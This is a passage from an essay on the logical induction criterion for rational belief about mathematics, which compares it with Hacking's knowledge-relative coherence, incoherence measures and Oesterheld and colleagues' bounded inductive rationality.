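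Nobody can therefore tell from a finite record of prices whether a reasoner meets the criterion. The same is true of the weaker versions, because they count only gains without limit. Suppose the coin-toss reasoner keeps its prices for a trillion days. Its record up to then is the same whether it next adopts a logical inductor's prices or keeps its own forever. It meets the original criterion if it switches, but only some of the weaker versions if it doesn't.

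### No deadline for recovering

One could try to repair this by requiring the price of every theorem to rise above, say, 90 cents for good by a deadline calculable from the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic can have such deadlines for every level of confidence. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence φ and each ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ and, in parallel, for a missed deadline. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limit price below 1, so for some small ε the price eventually misses the deadline and the second search succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

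This proof uses non-dogmatism, which depends on the disputed part of the gain clause. However, a variation on the argument, derived here, shows that no computable market with coherent limit prices can keep to a deadline. That includes every computable market that passes the weaker, guaranteed-gain version of the criterion.

Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a deadline after which its price stays above 90 cents if it is a theorem. The program could then wait until the deadlines for a sentence and its negation had both passed and their prices added up to less than $1.80. This would eventually happen, because coherence brings the sum towards one dollar. If the sentence is a theorem, it would then cost more than 90 cents. If it is refutable, its negation would cost more than 90 cents, so the sentence would cost less than 90 cents. The program could therefore separate the theorems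 of arithmetic from the refutable sentences, which logicians have proved impossible.

Garrabrant and colleagues are frank about the speed of their own algorithm, whose good properties hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". Their proof allows a rough calculation of how poor. In the algorithm's merged trader, the kth trader on the list, with a budget of b dollars, gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The merged trader can never gain more than one dollar, and the other traders in it can together lose at most two. The kth trader's own gain is therefore at most

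3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

The tenth trader on the list, with a budget of one dollar, can earn at most $6,144. If that trader earns 10 cents a day from a single mistake in the prices, the bound allows the mistake to last 61,440 days. For the thousandth trader, the limit in dollars has 302 digits. The prices may improve much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it. The order of the list is also arbitrary, so one logical inductor may correct a mistake early while another corrects the same mistake very late.

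*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task will take.

### The average of two logical inductors

If two people have coherent prices, the average of their prices is coherent too, because the axioms of probability are linear. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the same is true of logical inductors, and Garrabrant answered no in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*.

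In his counterexample, the nth sentence is true exactly when the first inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. As with the earlier self-referential sentences, that day's price approaches 50 cents as n grows, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

The second inductor is much more powerful. Garrabrant builds it in the usual way, but admits every trader that runs in time polynomial in the time needed to calculate the first inductor's prices. Some of these traders can determine whether the sentence is true by calculating the first inductor's price. The second inductor's price therefore approaches a dollar for the true sentences and zero for the false ones.

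The average of the two prices is then close to 75 cents for each true sentence and 25 cents for each false one. An efficient trader that sees only the averages can buy a share when the price is near 75 cents, or sell one when it is near 25 cents, and wait for the deductive process to settle the sentence before trading again. The trader earns about 25 cents each round and never has more than one bet open, so it exploits the average.

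It is reasonable to count somebody who splits the difference between two rational advisers as irrational, even though that seems odd. Suppose one weather forecaster always knows whether it will rain and another always says 50%. Their average forecast is 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry one. Anyone who gives a probability of 75% to claims that are always true is badly calibrated, and this problem doesn't depend on infinity or self-reference. A person who noticed the pattern would stop averaging, so the result supports using the criterion as a test of learning.

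Garrabrant's example does show that being a logical inductor is unlike being coherent. One can check coherence from one day's prices, and averaging preserves it. The average in the example may look reasonable on any one day, and its fault appears only over many days. A reader of the post wondered whether averaging might work better if each inductor had to withstand traders who could see the other's prices, but did not settle the question.

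The counterexample is not a reason to prefer a weaker criterion. The trader's gains are guaranteed because proofs settle all its bets, so the average fails even the most lenient version of the criterion.

### Which traders count?

The criterion also depends on which traders are allowed to test the reasoner. The 2016 paper allows those that run in polynomial time, a choice that *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* calls "rather arbitrary". Allowing exponential-time traders instead would make the standard stricter.

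The post sketches a proof that the two standards are closely related. If we keep only an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ), and shorten the deductive process in the same way, the resulting sequence is a logical inductor even against exponential-time traders.

Suppose an exponential-time trader exploited the shortened sequence. Its nth order takes at most c · 2^(nᶜ) steps to compute, for some constant c. Once n is large, a polynomial-time trader has more time than that on day 2^(2ⁿ) of the original sequence, so it can place the exponential-time trader's nth order on that day and do nothing on the days between. The polynomial-time trader would then exploit the original inductor, which is impossible by the definition of a logical inductor.

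The converse fails, because a market can be an exponential-time inductor on those rare days and behave so badly in between that its prices never converge. The exponential-time test does not cover the more than four billion days between the fourth of them, day 65,536, and the fifth, day 4,294,967,296.

The theorem makes the choice of traders less important in one way, since a single inductor contains inductors for much stronger classes. But it also means that the strictness of the test depends on how one numbers the days. "Polynomial time" limits how fast a trader's running time may grow from one day to the next, and a day has no fixed length. Neither version of the test helps determine whether a person's beliefs this afternoon are reasonable.

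This does not affect the dispute about constant markets, because the traders that exploit the coin-toss reasoner are so simple that any plausible class would include them, and a constant market stays constant when days are removed.

### Coherence relative to what one knows

Hacking's 1967 proposal, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, applies instead to a person's beliefs at a particular moment. He objects that the usual theory would have someone calculate a remote digit of π before betting on it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He requires coherence only over the possibilities that the person's own knowledge leaves open, so a guaranteed loss counts against someone only if they know enough to see that it is guaranteed.

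On Hacking's view, a person may price a bet that pays a dollar if a certain digit is 7 at 10 cents until they learn the digit, and must then change the price to 0 or a dollar. He does not assume that people know everything their knowledge implies. Someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without having inferred q, and for them it is still open whether q is true.

Under Hacking's standard, the reasoner with a million bad days is incoherent on each of those days if it knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and prices the sentence at zero, whatever it does later. The plausible worlds of logical induction could play the same role as Hacking's open possibilities, with the deductive process representing what the reasoner knows. One could then require coherence over the plausible worlds every day, in addition to the original criterion. Universal inductors already have coherent prices from the first day.

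Hacking's standard doesn't require anyone to learn from experience. Suppose a person prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 91 cents for each new digit, and the nine other values at one cent each. The prices add up to a dollar, so they are coherent for anyone who has not worked out that digit. They remain coherent even after the person has seen a thousand digits, only about a hundred of which were 7s. A logical inductor would learn to price the 7s at about 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as close to Hacking's in spirit, but they object that proposals of this kind don't explain what the probability should be before somebody finds the proof.

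### Degrees of incoherence

Another approach measures how incoherent a reasoner's prices are, instead of simply passing or failing the reasoner. From the late 1990s, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures based on how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning in proportion to the size of the bets. Someone who buys one-dollar bets on a sentence and its negation at 51 cents each is sure to lose two cents, or 1% of the bets' two-dollar total. At 60 cents each, the loss is 20 cents, or 10%.

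The size of the loss depends on how one measures the size of the bets. Suppose a person makes both mistakes, about two unrelated sentences. The most they can be made to lose is still 10% of the total staked, because the bookmaker does best by exploiting only the larger mistake. The philosopher Julia Staffel has criticised measures that let the worst fault hide the others. If one instead limits each bet to a dollar and adds up the losses, the total is 22 cents, which counts both mistakes. This is also the smallest total change in the four prices that would make them coherent.

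De Bona and Staffel showed in 2017 that, for suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's beliefs more accurate. This gives a limited reasoner a reason to reduce its incoherence now, even if it can never remove it.

But in its classical form, the measure again requires logical omniscience when applied to mathematics. Suppose someone prices each of the ten possible values of an unknown digit at 10 cents. A bookmaker who knows the digit buys the true sentence and sells the nine false ones, gaining 90 cents on the purchase and 90 cents on the sales, for a sure total of $1.80. Someone else picks a digit at random and prices it at a dollar and the rest at nothing. They lose nothing if the guess is right, which happens one time in ten, and $2 otherwise, so their average loss is also $1.80. By this measure, a sensible estimate is no better on average than a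 blind guess.

Hacking would measure incoherence only over the possibilities that a person's knowledge leaves open. The ten equal prices are then coherent, but so is the blind guess, as long as the digit is unknown. Neither way of measuring incoherence favours the person who has learned how often each digit occurs.

Logical induction provides some of what is missing, but only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an endless series of groups of seven sentences. Exactly three sentences in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which. If a program can write the groups down quickly, a logical inductor learns to make each group's prices add up to about three dollars, well before anyone can work out which sentences are true. Its incoherence on such groups therefore shrinks towards zero, though nobody can say how small it will be on a given day.

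### Testing promises on rewards received

The most developed rival criterion applies to choices instead of prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces one decision after another. In round t it picks one of the available options, estimates its reward as eₜ, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for the options the agent did not pick.

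The agent is tested against a set of *hypotheses*, such as all those a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward hₜ. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

First, it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. For every ε > 0, from some round T onwards, the average

(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

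must stay at or below ε.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. If a hypothesis does this in only finitely many rounds, the agent may ignore it. Otherwise the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it, which it gets by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and keeping a record,

Σ (rₜ − hₜ),

summed over those test rounds. The record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

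Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known sum xₜ or the value, 0 or 1, of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and predicts a payoff of exactly xₜ. This prediction is always right, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent must eventually expect at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, they pay more on average than this hypothesis predicts, so the agent must also eventually expect at least about 1/2. The agent may not overestimate, so it must earn the larger of the two amounts on average. To do so, it must choose the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known sum when xₜ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

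The agent also escapes the trap described earlier, in which a bettor's false claim about the $10 note keeps an agent taking the $5 note. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the $10 note and predicts a reward of $10. Because that is more than the agent expects, the agent must try the hypothesis repeatedly, and it gets the $10 each time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it owns. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, and these allowances add up to infinity over time, so even a hypothesis with a bad record is tested again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount would not be enough.

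This standard does not help with a single decision either. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory telling people at what odds to bet on a particular unproved conjecture "cannot exist", and their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. In one way, the theory tolerates more mistakes than logical induction does. Suppose one option always pays 50 cents and the other always pays nothing, but some hypothesis keeps promising a dollar for the worthless one. In the long run the agent cannot expect more than 50 cents on average, so the hypothesis outbids it forever. The agent must therefore choose the worthless option infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

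The test counts only rewards actually received, and a bet on an undecided sentence never pays. Such a bet therefore has no effect on the result, and the theory does not determine its price. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one could strengthen their requirement so that it implies the coherence properties of logical inductors.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A defender of the criterion can accept all this and reply that it was meant only as a necessary condition for rational belief. It rules out a reasoner who ignores a theorem forever, which is irrational, and a separate requirement can address the different fault of being absurd for a million days. Nobody can require a computable reasoner to avoid all early mistakes, because it is impossible even to calculate a date by which it will have corrected them.

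Judging methods this way has a long tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), revised in June 2026, learning theorists ask whether a method will settle on the right answer whatever the evidence turns out to be. One method is to conclude that all ravens are black after seeing the first black one, and to abandon that conclusion only after seeing a raven of another colour. This method always ends up at the right answer, although nobody may ever know that it has. A sceptic who never generalises will never reach the truth if all ravens are black. This is a good argument against the sceptic, and it is entirely about the long run.

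Learning theorists also face the objection that a method can do anything at first and still end up right. One of their answers is to prefer methods that need the fewest changes of mind, which can restrict what a method may conclude today. This does not work well in mathematics. Suppose the question is whether the deductive process will ever prove a given sentence. A reasoner who answers no until a proof appears changes its mind at most once. One who guesses yes early must eventually switch to no if no proof comes, and a later proof can then force a second change. Counting changes of mind therefore favours waiting for proofs, which is the slow behaviour that logical induction was designed to improve on.

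The defender's reply answers the charge that the criterion is too weak, but not the charge that it is too strong. One can always add requirements to a necessary condition. But if P∞ or the coin-toss reasoner is rational, the criterion is not necessary, and adding requirements cannot make it so.

The rival standards do little to settle that dispute. The reasoner in the table's last column holds, from the first day, the coherent prices that P∞ gives conditional on Peano arithmetic being inconsistent.

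| Standard | Absurd for a million days, then a logical inductor | P∞ held from the first day | Certain forever that arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction, original version | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Logical induction, guaranteed-gain version | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Coherence relative to knowledge | Fails on each bad day | Passes | Passes |
| Degrees of incoherence | Large fault on each bad day | No fault | No fault |
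| Bounded inductive rationality | Passes, if its choices follow the same pattern | No verdict | No verdict |

The two single-day standards agree with the guaranteed-gain version about the last two reasoners. This agreement weakly supports that version, since neither standard was designed to evaluate how beliefs change over time.

Adding strict coherence to Hacking's standard comes closer to a solution. A person could then give probability 0 only to what they know to be false. The reasoner who is certain that arithmetic is inconsistent would fail from the first day, without any appeal to unlimited gains. P∞ would pass if we count it as knowing every theorem, because it gives a positive price to everything the theory does not refute. But the person who prices a bet that each new digit is a 7 at 91 cents would also pass, as would a reasoner who halves its price for an undecided sentence every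 day. Only a test that covers many days could exclude either of them, and a betting test of that kind again has to specify which possible gains count.
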